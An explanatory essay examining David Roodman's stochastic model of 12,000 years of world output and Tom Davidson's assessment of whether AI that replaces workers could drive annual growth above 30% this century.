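# David Roodman's growth model in Tom Davidson's report on AI and explosive growth

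## Davidson's question and Roodman's model

David Roodman's growth model is a statistical model of the world economy over the last 12,000 years. It relates the growth rate of gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, to the size of GWP. When Roodman projected the model forward from 2019, output went to infinity around the middle of this century. He built it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. A year later, his colleague Tom Davidson examined it as one line of evidence in a longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), published that June. Davidson asked whether GWP might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he called explosive growth. At that rate the world economy would double every two or three years, instead of every 20 to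 30 as it does now.

### Why Open Philanthropy asked

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted to know how large AI's effects might be and how soon they might come. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had drafted a forecast of "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. She put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

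Those numbers are high for an extraordinary claim, but the definition makes it possible to check them using evidence from outside AI research. Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that strong economic grounds for expecting about 3% growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and therefore transformative AI in Cotra's sense. Davidson only had to find out whether economics rules out Cotra's forecast, which is easier than showing that explosive growth is likely.

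Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into factories and homes. Davidson estimates that the same change would have taken seven years if growth had been ten times as fast.

### Two trends, three stories

Past growth supports conflicting forecasts. Frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries, has stayed near 2% a year for about 150 years. Extrapolating that rate to 2100, with a little added for rising population and for poorer countries catching up, gives GWP growth slightly above 2% a year.

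Growth in gross world product (GWP) has sped up over the last 10,000 years. On Davidson's figures, GWP grew by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,000 years, and the second took only a few hundred. Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time, exponential when the rate is constant, and sub-exponential when it falls. Simply extending the historical pattern gives 30% annual growth within a few decades.

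As records of the past, the trends are compatible. Frontier growth leaves out population and catch-up, and it covers a much shorter stretch of time. The trouble starts when forecasters extend them to 2100, and Davidson sorts the resulting views into three stories:

- The standard story extends growth since about 1900 and expects roughly today's rate or less.
- The explosive growth story extends the 10,000-year acceleration of GWP and reaches 30% growth by 2100.
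- The ignorance story holds that people understand past changes in growth too poorly to expect another one or to rule it out.

Roodman's model belongs to the explosive growth story. It replaces the eyeballed extrapolation with an equation and attaches probabilities to the result.

### The equation

The full account is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The paper bears the date 15 June 2020. Roodman posted it to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, and the posted text still projects from output in 2019. It starts from this equation:

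dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

Y is GWP, and dY/dt is how fast it rises. The term sY^(1+B) stands for reinvestment. Society puts part of its output into things that raise later output, such as machines, schooling, children and research, and s combines the share it puts in with how much that investment yields. δ is a constant rate of gain or loss that doesn't depend on the size of the economy. A negative δ means depreciation, as machines wear out, people die and skills fade.

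The parameter that matters most is B, the scale effect. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

growth rate = sY^B + δ

If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets bigger, and if B is positive, growth speeds up. A positive B is plausible because a bigger economy can support more people looking for new ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it.

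A positive B also sends output to infinity by a definite date. This isn't obvious, since one might think the growth rate could just go on rising for ever. Doubling times show what happens. Ignore δ, set B at 0.55, and start with an economy growing at 3% a year. Its output doubles after about 19 years, then again after 13, then after 9, then after 6. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so the waiting times form a shrinking geometric series, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 61 years. The exact solution Roodman gives for this case is

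Y = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

where Y₀ is output at the start. The bracket reaches zero, and Y reaches infinity, when t equals 1 divided by (B × the starting growth rate).

If the depreciation term δ is negative, an economy with output below (−δ/s)^(1/B) shrinks instead of taking off. In Roodman's preferred fit, this threshold is about $69 million a year, far below his figure of $1.6 billion for world output in 10,000 BCE.

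### Adding chance

History has plagues and lucky inventions in it, and a smooth curve has neither. Roodman therefore adds a random term:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a step in a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to elapsed time, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock is independent of the ones before it, but its effect on the level of output lasts. If a plague cuts GWP, the economy continues from the lower level, with no earlier trend line to return to. Each run of the equation from the same starting point gives a different history. Roodman's companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows twenty such runs. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and some still have not exploded by 5000 CE.

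Roodman uses the square root more for mathematical convenience than for economic reasons. With the shocks scaled this way, the substitution X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into a process that William Feller solved in 1951, known in finance as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. Roodman can then write down the exact probability distribution of GWP at any later date, given its value now. This choice makes the model less flexible, because B now governs both the trend and the way shocks scale with the economy, and he concedes that the fit may misjudge how random economic history was. As a share of GWP, the shocks grow in proportion to Y^(B/2) while the trend grows in proportion to Y^B, so the model forecasts that bad luck will do less to hold the economy back as it gets bigger.

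### Fitting the model to 12,000 years

Roodman's preferred data series has 36 points, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Gross world product is population times income per person, in 1990 dollars. The 10,000 BCE figure assumes 4 million people at $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The 2019 figure is $73.6 trillion. Before 1500, Maddison offers income estimates only for the years 1 and 1000. Roodman fills in the other early dates by assuming that income moved with population, so the ancient part of the series mostly reflects population estimates. He also gives older observations less weight, based on published error margins that run from ±100% for 10,000 BCE to ±1% for 2000. The oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

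Roodman fits the model by maximum likelihood. For each pair of neighbouring data points, he computes how probable the later value was, given the earlier one, and he searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series most probable. The method works even though the data points are 5,000 years apart at one end of the series and nine years apart at the other. Michael Kremer's 1993 study of world population, the nearest precedent, used a form of regression that doesn't treat intervals of different lengths consistently. Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. His method estimated B with essentially no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's.

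### What the fit gives

Roodman estimates B at 0.55 on his preferred data, with a standard error of 0.05. Since 2^0.55 is 1.46, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46% on average. His estimate of δ is so close to zero that δ hardly affects modern growth. A statistical test firmly rejects the version of the model with constant exponential growth. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

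Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. The chance that it never does is about 10^-69.

Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the forecast date. In the fitted equation, the world economy grows at about 7% a year in 2019, and 1/(0.55 × 0.07) is 26 years, which gives 2045. Actual growth was about half the fitted rate, and this misfit makes the forecast date earlier.

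The figure of 10^-69 is the probability of avoiding infinity if the equation always holds. It is not a sensible estimate of anything about the real future, because the equation could stop applying. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make explosion possible but not inevitable. Explosion remained almost certain in the model because, at today's scale, the trend is much larger than the shocks.

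The 2047 date is also less certain than its standard error of eight years suggests, because Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data and got considerably different results.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
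| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

He prefers the last version, though only "mildly". Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids treating humans before and after language developed as one system, and using every tenth year after 1950 keeps short-run ups and downs from distorting the estimate of B. Both reasons are sensible, but the yearly data put the median at 2073, outside his 95% range of 2047 ± 16 years, so a defensible choice about sampling moves the median by more than the measured statistical error.

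Davidson's date is earlier because he wants the first year of 30% growth, which comes before growth becomes infinite. The median for that year is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. (An appendix to his report gives slightly different figures, 2044 and 2033 to 2063.) A gap of a few years between the two dates is about right, because in the equation without shocks, growth takes 1/(0.55 × 0.30), or roughly six years, to go from 30% to infinity. Roodman's ±16 years describes how precisely the median can be estimated from the data, whereas Davidson's range describes when growth would first reach 30% if the model were correct.

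### The trouble with infinity

No economy can produce infinite output, so there is reason to doubt a model that predicts it. Davidson quotes a jibe by Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

The model also has an awkward precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, without depreciation or shocks, to world population. They projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman thinks they chose the day as a joke, but they meant the fit seriously, and the curve had matched 2,000 years of data well. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after they published, and had halved by 2020.

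Roodman accepts that output will not become infinite. He takes an infinity in a model as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions it suits, and that something it omits has begun to matter. He discusses several possible omissions. Calculus treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread across the world at once, but real inventions take time to spread. Correcting for this removes the infinity, but output could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen. The model also holds investment habits fixed, though people would surely change them in such a fast-changing world. It ignores the energy and natural resources that production uses up.

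To see how natural resources might affect growth, Roodman simulated a more detailed economy with separate stocks of technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources. In this version, resources renewed slowly and production depleted them. Output took off about a thousand years sooner than in the version with fixed resources, but then resources plunged and output fell to zero.

He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, and it assumes that nobody reacts as resources run out. But it shows that an accelerating economy can match the long run-up in the historical data without growing to infinity. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, and that the instability could end in a boom or a collapse. This conclusion is much broader than a forecast of 30% growth. The possibility of collapse comes from the resource simulation,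 whose numbers Roodman chose for illustration. The fitted equation gives collapse practically no chance from today's level of output.

Davidson's narrower reply is that a failure at infinity is only weak evidence of a failure at 30%, since scientific models commonly work within limits and fail beyond them. We also have a specific reason to expect the failure at infinity. The cycle in which output funds better technology and more capital, which then raise output again, must stop once people are using the available physical resources as well as possible. This doesn't show that the cycle stops before growth reaches 30%. He adds that some growth models pass 30% without ever reaching infinity, such as those with fully automated production and technology that improves at a fixed pace.

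Davidson seems right about this objection. In Roodman's fitted equation, growth reaches 30% when GWP is between ten and fourteen times its 2019 level. That economy would be very large but far from infinite, and GWP grew about fourteenfold between 1950 and 2019. But we can't tell from his reply where the model stops applying. It might hold until growth is above 30%, or it might have failed already, as von Foerster's curve did within a decade of its publication.

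## How well the historical record supports the forecast

Roodman's equation gives probabilities for every later value of GWP as well as a central forecast, so we can check whether it has already failed. Davidson explains the test using the year 1700. We fit the model using only the data up to 1600, then start from actual GWP in 1600 and calculate how probable the model makes each possible value for 1700. If the actual value is above the 90th percentile, the economy grew much faster than the model predicted, and if it is below the 10th, the economy grew much more slowly. Davidson uses these percentiles to describe how "surprised" the model is by each data point.

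This test is harder than the comparison in which actual GWP mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, because that comparison used parameters estimated from the whole series, including the points being compared.

### Runs of misses

GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. The 1980 value was between the 40th and 50th percentiles, and the values for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were between the 20th and 30th. So the model underestimated growth during industrialisation and has overestimated it in recent decades.

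None of the recent values is alarming taken singly, and Davidson concludes that they give only a moderate reason to distrust the model. The runs are more worrying. If the model were right, the percentile of one data point would tell us nothing about the percentile of the next. Three in a row above the 90th would then have a chance of one in a thousand, and four in a row below the 30th a chance of less than one in a hundred. (These odds are not Davidson's, and they overstate the problem, since anyone who looks back over a series can find an odd run in it.)

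Roodman also fitted the model to income per person in France, his stand-in for the economic frontier. Every French observation after 1870 fell below the model's median prediction, most between the 20th and 35th percentiles.

Growth has stalled before and then sped up again, so Davidson compared the recent slowdown with earlier ones. He counts any period in which the growth rate doesn't rise as a slowdown, even if the rate holds steady. From 200 BCE to 1000 CE, growth was slower than in the previous thousand years, and the world economy expanded by a factor of 1.7. It didn't expand at all from 1200 to 1400, but it has expanded by a factor of 5.4 since 1970.

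Roodman's equation ties the growth rate to the size of the economy, not to elapsed time, so fifty years can test it even though that is short compared with twelve centuries. With B at 0.55, a 5.4-fold rise in output should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5, but growth has been slower than it was before 1970. Davidson takes this as a weak sign that the slowdown has a systematic cause. His main candidate is the demographic transition, in which richer people began having fewer children after about 1880.

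He estimates that the slowdown at the frontier is two to three times as large. Growth there has shown little sign of accelerating since about 1900, while output in the leading countries has risen ten- to fifteenfold. Davidson thinks this evidence counts even though Roodman built his model for the whole world and a single country's growth depends partly on ideas from elsewhere. His reason is that GWP can't accelerate for long unless the richest countries accelerate too. These countries have also raised the share of income they spend on research. The model predicts acceleration even with that share fixed, so their steady growth is even harder to reconcile with it.

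Davidson argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if the frontier advanced in spurts and poorer countries caught up in between so neatly that world output stayed on a smooth path, as a defender of the model might argue. If progress at the frontier does come in spurts, nobody knows when the next one will start.

### Weak data and missing data

Figures for GWP before about 1500 are very poor, but their errors have little effect on the forecast date. When Roodman moved the data points to the tops and bottoms of their error ranges, the median year of explosive growth changed by less than five years. Choosing a different starting point or sampling interval changed his dates much more. Errors in the ancient figures matter little because nobody doubts that ancient growth was far slower than modern growth, and any curve of this type fitted to such data will bend upwards.

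However, a stable date is not evidence that the curve is right. Davidson thinks the errors in the data are large enough that true growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. In that case the fitted model would give much the same forecast, but the record would no longer show the smooth acceleration that is the main empirical reason for believing the model. The model also fits other data series less well. Using GWP per person, or income per person at the frontier, shifts the forecast by a few decades, though it still falls before 2100.

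Davidson also removed the oldest data altogether and refitted the model:

| First year of data | Roodman's model: median year of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 |
| 1 CE | 2051 |
| 1000 | 2091 |
| 1300 | 2098 |
| 1600 | 2171 |
| 1800 | 2213 |

The model gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability above 50% only if the data start in 1300 or earlier. Shorter series give later dates because the slowdown since 1950 makes up more of the evidence. The last three rows are also unreliable. The model fits those series only if the economy loses between 8% and 17% of its output to depreciation every year, which is unrealistic. When Davidson stopped the fitting procedure early, at a lower rate of depreciation, the dates moved several decades earlier.

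He says an obvious drawback of discarding old data is that it loses information. That's fair, but leaving out the first millennium moves the forecast from 2051 to 2091, so the forecast depends heavily on a period for which Maddison gives two estimates of income.

The model also describes history badly when Roodman fits it to data from the past million years. When run from the start of that period, the fitted model implies a 98% chance that humanity eventually collapses, most likely within the first few hundred thousand years. Davidson considers this a weak objection, because most of that period came before language, which he dates to perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 years ago, and because people couldn't accumulate much capital until they settled in one place.

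But both points imply that the equation changes when people gain a new way to share ideas or store wealth, and the model can't predict the next such change.

### Why the forecast starts at 7%

Roodman's model misses several times in a row because it assumes that each random shock is independent of earlier ones. Even after several decades of slow growth, it predicts that growth will return at once to the fitted curve. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7.1%. Actual world growth was about 3% when Davidson wrote, and it had averaged 3.65% over the previous 20 years.

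Treating shocks to growth as independent makes the model's forecast dates earlier and the range around them too narrow. Independent shocks tend to cancel out, but in reality whatever slows growth in one decade may well slow it in the next.

A short calculation, which comes from neither Roodman nor Davidson, shows how much the starting rate matters. Leave out δ and the random shocks, so that the growth rate g equals sY^B. When Y grows at rate g, Y^B grows at rate Bg, and therefore

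dg/dt = Bg²

If growth starts at g₀, the time it takes to reach 30% is

years = (1/g₀ − 1/0.30) / B

With B at 0.55, an economy growing at 7.1% reaches 30% growth in (14.1 − 3.3)/0.55, or about 20 years. An economy growing at 3% needs (33.3 − 3.3)/0.55, or about 55 years. Counting from 2019, the dates are 2039 and 2074, and the 35-year difference comes entirely from the starting growth rate.

Davidson tried something similar with the full model, including its shocks. He halved the model's underlying growth rate at every instant, which lowered its median prediction for growth in 2019 to 3.55%. The median year of explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2070, with an 80% range of 2056 to 2136.

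### The growth multiplier model

Halving the growth rate is a crude fix, so Davidson also built a variant of Roodman's model that starts from current growth and lets slow periods influence later ones. He calls it the growth multiplier model, or in places the "growth differences" model. It keeps the central idea that growth tends to change by some multiple each time the economy expands by a given factor. It works as follows:

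1. Divide history into periods in which GWP grows by a fixed factor, r. With r set at 2, each period is one doubling.
2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each period's growth rate by the one before it. The result is a growth multiplier. World growth was 1.19 times as fast in 2000–2019 as in 1977–2000, for example, so that multiplier is 1.19.
4. Pick one of the past multipliers at random and apply it to the latest growth rate. If the latest rate is 4% and the multiplier is 1.25, growth in the next period is 5%.
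5. Work out how long the period lasts. At 5% a year, GWP doubles in about 14 years.
6. Repeat from the new growth rate, and run the whole procedure many times to get a distribution of dates.

On average, the growth rate rose by about 40% each time GWP doubled, close to the 46% in Roodman's fit. But the new model has no underlying curve for growth to return to, because each growth rate is a multiple of the one before it.

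Davidson added two refinements. He can make older multipliers less likely to be picked, because ancient growth may tell us less about this century. His preferred discount multiplies an observation's weight by 0.9 for each halving of GWP going back in time. Relative to an observation from 2000, one from 1940 gets 73% of the weight, one from 1820 gets 53%, and one from 3000 BCE gets 23%. He also adds each multiplier the model picks to the list of past ones, so a simulated run of slow growth makes further slow growth more likely.

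With r at 1.6, his preferred value, and no discount on old data, the median year of explosive growth is 2082 (2084 in his sensitivity table), and the 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870. With the preferred discount, the median is 2093. The chance of explosive growth is then 10% by 2036 and 70% by 2200, and in 15% of simulations it never happens.

Starting from a realistic growth rate accounts for most of the delay in the median, since the halved version of Roodman's model already gives 2070. Letting growth in one period carry over into the next mainly widens the range in both directions. The growth multiplier model therefore has a much later median than Roodman's but nearly the same 10% date (2036 against 2034).

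The 15% chance of no explosion depends on the second refinement. When Davidson removed it and sampled only from real history, that chance fell to zero and the date by which an explosion is 70% likely moved from 2200 to 2147, but the median date changed by only three years. He suspects the refinement is controversial. He argues that if we lived through five periods of slowing growth, we would revise our forecast for the sixth, so the forecast should also change in a simulation that contains five such periods.

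The median also depends on the choice of r and on how steeply one discounts the past:

| Weight multiplier per halving of GWP | r = 2 | r = 1.6 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 2071 | 2084 | 2087 |
| 0.9 | 2075 | 2093 | 2108 |
| 0.8 | 2090 | 2130 | 2170 |
| 0.7 | 2105 | 2274 | 3756 |

Davidson regards discounts of 0.8 and below as unreasonable, because they give overwhelming weight to the last 50 years in a forecast that looks much further ahead. He also distrusts values of r below 1.5, because the ancient data points are too far apart to show how growth changed over such small expansions. Someone who thinks the economy changed fundamentally around 1900 could reasonably want a steeper discount than he does, and would get a median in the next century for most values of r.

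The new model's forecast is less sensitive than Roodman's to the removal of old data. Its median date for explosive growth stays between 2082 and 2093 for data starting in 1300 or earlier, then moves to 2117 for data starting in 1600 and 2302 for data starting in 1800. Even with only the data from 1800 onward, it gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2059.

For forecasting from past growth alone, Davidson put more weight on this model than on Roodman's, but he didn't think it was right either. It has less theory behind it, and it overcorrects, because a single slow period lowers growth in every later period by the same proportion. He thinks some return to the long-run trend is more likely. He sketched an intermediate version in which each shock carries over only part of the previous one, so the effect of a slow period fades, but he didn't build it. His view implies a median between 2043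 and 2093 for anyone who accepts the basic idea of a long, smooth acceleration.

### A smooth acceleration or one slow step

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, doubts that basic idea. On his step-change view, the economy grew at a low and fairly steady rate for thousands of years, went through a single slow transition around the industrial revolution, between about 1500 and 1900, and then grew at a high and fairly steady rate. Garfinkel found very little evidence of smooth acceleration before industrialization, and he considers the pre-industrial data highly unreliable. The three data points above the 90th percentile (1820, 1870 and 1913) are what one would expect if he is right.

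Roodman's main graph shows that a curve exploding around 2050 broadly fits the data, but it is a poor way to tell a smooth acceleration from a transition lasting four centuries. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one measures time remaining until 2050, so the 8,000 years from 10,000 to 2000 BCE take up about as much room as the 40 years from 1980 to 2020. On these scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line.

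Roodman answered that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), as Kremer had found for population. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 and thinks the important question is whether it is above zero. He also complained that critics seldom specify a statistical model. Any curve fits history if every discrepancy is attributed to unexplained error. One has to check whether the errors look random, because a run of errors in the same direction suggests that the model's structure is wrong.

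Roodman largely conceded that his model has a problem. He agreed that growth may be best seen as accelerating in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

Roodman is right that any B above zero eventually produces an explosion, but an explosion by 2100 requires a larger B. By the formula used above for the starting rate, B must be at least 30/81, or about 0.37, for growth to rise from 3% in 2019 to 30% by 2100. Davidson got conflicting results when he tested whether B is that large in data without the industrial revolution. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 1600, he estimated B at 0.18, with a median explosion date of 2951. Starting in 5000 BCE instead raised B to 0.50 and moved the median date to 2305. Kremer's regression method gave 0.34, with a standard error of 0.14. Data since 1800 gave only 0.03, though that is one of the fits with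 unrealistic depreciation.

Davidson thinks these results show some acceleration both before and after the industrial revolution, but too little for Roodman's model to predict 30% growth this century when fitted to either period alone. To him, the GWP data look more like a smooth rise than a step, while French income per person looks more like a step around 1800. He calls the step-change objection plausible but says the ancient data are too uncertain to settle it. He still thinks a feedback between output, population and ideas probably helped speed up growth over the very long run, partly because of Kremer's separate evidence on isolated societies. But he accepts that Roodman's equation leaves out important structural changes that happened around the industrial revolution.

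## What growth theory adds: the model holds only if AI can replace workers

Roodman's equation contains only one quantity, GWP, so it can't explain why a bigger economy should grow faster. The explanation comes from a fuller model behind it, which Davidson simplifies to

Y = A K^α L^β W^(1−α−β)

Output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines and buildings), labor L and a fixed amount of land W. The exponents α and β measure how strongly output responds to capital and labor. If α is 0.4, 10% more capital yields about 4% more output. Society spends a constant share of output on each of capital, labor and technology, so all three are accumulable inputs, meaning they increase when output increases.

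If a country with land to spare doubles its factories and workers, output doubles without new inventions, because the new factories can use the existing designs. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Scarce land weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With a land exponent of 0.1, doubling the other three inputs multiplies output by about 3.7. The extra output feeds more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again, so growth speeds up.

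Kremer's 1993 paper has some evidence that larger populations invent more. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. All their people were hunter-gatherers at the start. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance.

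But five cases are not many, and large regions differ from small ones in other ways, such as the number of plants and animals that people could domesticate. The match also doesn't show whether the effect was strong enough to make growth accelerate. Modern countries don't provide a better test. Large economies don't grow faster than small ones, but as the economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1997, a small country like Belgium grows mostly on ideas from elsewhere.

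### The missing link since 1880

Davidson's central objection to Roodman's model is that extra output no longer increases the supply of labor, which breaks the model's feedback loop between the two. When food was scarce, more output plausibly did mean more people. In rich countries that stopped with the demographic transition, the fall in births after about 1880, and extra output now makes people richer and better educated instead.

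This would explain why Roodman's model overpredicts recent growth, and the dates match fairly well. The model overpredicts growth at the frontier from about 1900, soon after births there began to fall, and growth in GWP from about 1960, around the time world population growth peaked. Davidson takes the misfit as confirmation that the model works only while population responds to output. The matching dates support this explanation, but less strongly than if someone had used it to predict the failure.

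If we ignore depreciation, labor in Roodman's model follows dL/dt = sY. Dividing by L gives a growth rate of s(Y/L), so the workforce's growth rate is proportional to income per person. If people become ten times richer, the workforce should grow ten times as fast. In rich countries, population growth has generally slowed as incomes have risen.

Charles Jones published a more realistic version in 2001. His equations for output and ideas resemble Roodman's, but in his model people divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. As incomes rise from bare subsistence, fewer people die and parents can afford more children, so population growth speeds up, and growth in technology and income speeds up with it. Above a certain income, wages are so high that people choose work over more children. Population growth then falls to a constant rate that Jones sets from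 outside the model, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth. Growth in his model couldn't explode even without the fall in births, because each child takes a fixed amount of a parent's time.

Davidson concludes that, by default, Roodman's model gives us no reason to expect growth to accelerate this century, because it relies on a link between output and population that no longer exists. But he says AI that can replace human workers would restore the link.

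He illustrates this with an extreme case in which Google announces robots that can do any job a person can, for less money. The labor supply is then people plus robots, and society can use its output to build more robots. Nobody has to give up working time to raise robots, so neither of Jones's limits applies. Economists already use the equation dL/dt = sY for investment in machines, though it describes modern families badly.

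We can also think of the robots as capital. Extra laptops stop being useful once everybody has one, because each needs a person to operate it. If AI can do the operator's work, adding capital stays useful. Standard models of twentieth-century growth then predict acceleration too, for plausible parameter values.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Even with unlimited robots, progress might slow because the easy discoveries are gone. Economists often write the growth of technology as dA/dt = A^φ X, where A is the level of technology and X is research effort. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from American data. If we round that to −2, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

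Growth can still accelerate if research effort rises faster than that. Davidson tests this in a model where capital, labor and land produce both goods and ideas:

Y = A^η K^α L_Y^γ W^(1−α−γ)

dA/dt = A^φ K^β L_A^λ W^(1−β−λ)

L_Y and L_A are the people working in production and in research, with exponents γ and λ. Their numbers don't depend on output, so γ and λ drop out of the condition for growth to accelerate without limit:

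ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ

- η is the strength of technology's effect on output.
- α is capital's exponent in producing goods.
- β is capital's exponent in producing ideas.
- φ is the effect of existing technology on the ease of further discovery.

The right side measures how much harder research becomes as technology improves. If technology doubles, research inputs must rise by a factor of 2^(1−φ) to keep it growing at the same rate. The left side measures how much progress adds to research inputs. Doubling technology raises output, which allows more investment in capital, which raises output again, until both have risen by a factor of 2^(η/(1−α)). The added capital raises research inputs by a factor of 2^(ηβ/(1−α)).

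With η at 1 and φ at −2, the right side is 3. Capital earns about 40% of income today, so α and β are both 0.4. The left side is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which is less than 3, so growth doesn't accelerate.

Now suppose that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a measure of how easily one can take the other's place, rises above 1. More capital can then raise output without limit even if the number of workers is fixed. In this case α and β cover capital and labor together. With both at 0.9, the left side is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and growth accelerates. (Davidson's text prints "α + β = 0.9", which must be a misprint, since it doesn't give his own result of 9.)

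The result is less secure than it looks from comparing 9 with 3. If land and other fixed inputs have an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.1, α and β are 0.75, the left side falls to 3, and the acceleration disappears.

It also matters which jobs AI can do. If it replaces workers only in research, the condition for explosive growth becomes ηβ > 1−φ, which isn't met because ηβ is 0.9, far below the 3 on the other side. Davidson still expects fully automated research to bring explosive growth, mainly because the automated researchers could work out how to automate everything else. In a revised review of the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research may not be enough by itself. Automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically.

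Davidson doubts that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century mainly because ideas became much harder to find, rather than because birth rates fell. On Bloom's data, growth in the simplified Roodman model accelerates only if the exponents on capital and any other accumulable input besides technology add up to more than 0.75. Capital's exponent is only 0.4, but if population had kept responding to output, labor would also have counted, bringing the sum to about 0.9. Growth would then have kept accelerating, even with today's steep diminishing returns.

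Roodman's own fit to 12,000 years of data is awkward for this argument because it implies much milder diminishing returns. If returns diminished that slowly, capital alone would have kept growth accelerating after the transition. Davidson rejects that estimate for the modern period because growth has not accelerated over the last 120 years.

### Tasks that machines can't do

These models treat labor as a single thing that AI either can or can't replace. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead divided the economy into many essential tasks. If machines make bread and cheese instantly but a person must still assemble the sandwiches, output is limited by how fast that person works. Such a bottleneck would explain why a century of automation hasn't raised growth. It also means that one essential task that machines never learn to do could eventually hold back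 the whole economy.

Davidson accepts that the growth rate could not keep rising for ever if an essential task still needed human workers. But growth could be very fast for a while before that task became a bottleneck. If the last human job were caring for people, output of everything else could rise rapidly until care made up most of GDP. Growth could also keep accelerating without full automation, provided that machines took over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year. He doubts that a preference for human workers would be enough to prevent explosive growth, since a single group without that preference could outgrow everyone else.

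Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments might also keep growth below 30% a year. Davidson replies that the incentive to remove such obstacles would be huge, that one willing country would be enough, and that some businesses and biological populations already grow that fast. The comparison with businesses is weak because a fast-growing firm can draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, while the world economy has no outside supply. Davidson finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive but leans towards thinking that no bottleneck would prevent 30% growth.

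Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the task model, reviewed the report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* and called 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so might do so again, because the ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth, while we know that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio is fragile, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

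The larger disagreement was over bottlenecks. Jones noted that one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, yet such feats hardly affect GDP, because corn became cheap and farming shrank to a couple of percent of the economy. Automating a task may not even let us scale it up. For example, adding self-driving cars to a road doesn't get anybody across town faster. Jones also expected pilots, doctors and public unions to resist job losses. Davidson answered that resistance could delay explosive growth but not prevent it permanently, because regions that allowed automation would pull ahead.

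They then put numbers on the bottleneck. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise. A formula from Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, shows how two economists can be so far apart:

gain in output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A low σ means that doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. With s at one half, the formula gives the following (the last column is simple arithmetic and comes from none of these authors):

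| σ | Output rises to | Years of 30% growth this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.6 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 7.9 |

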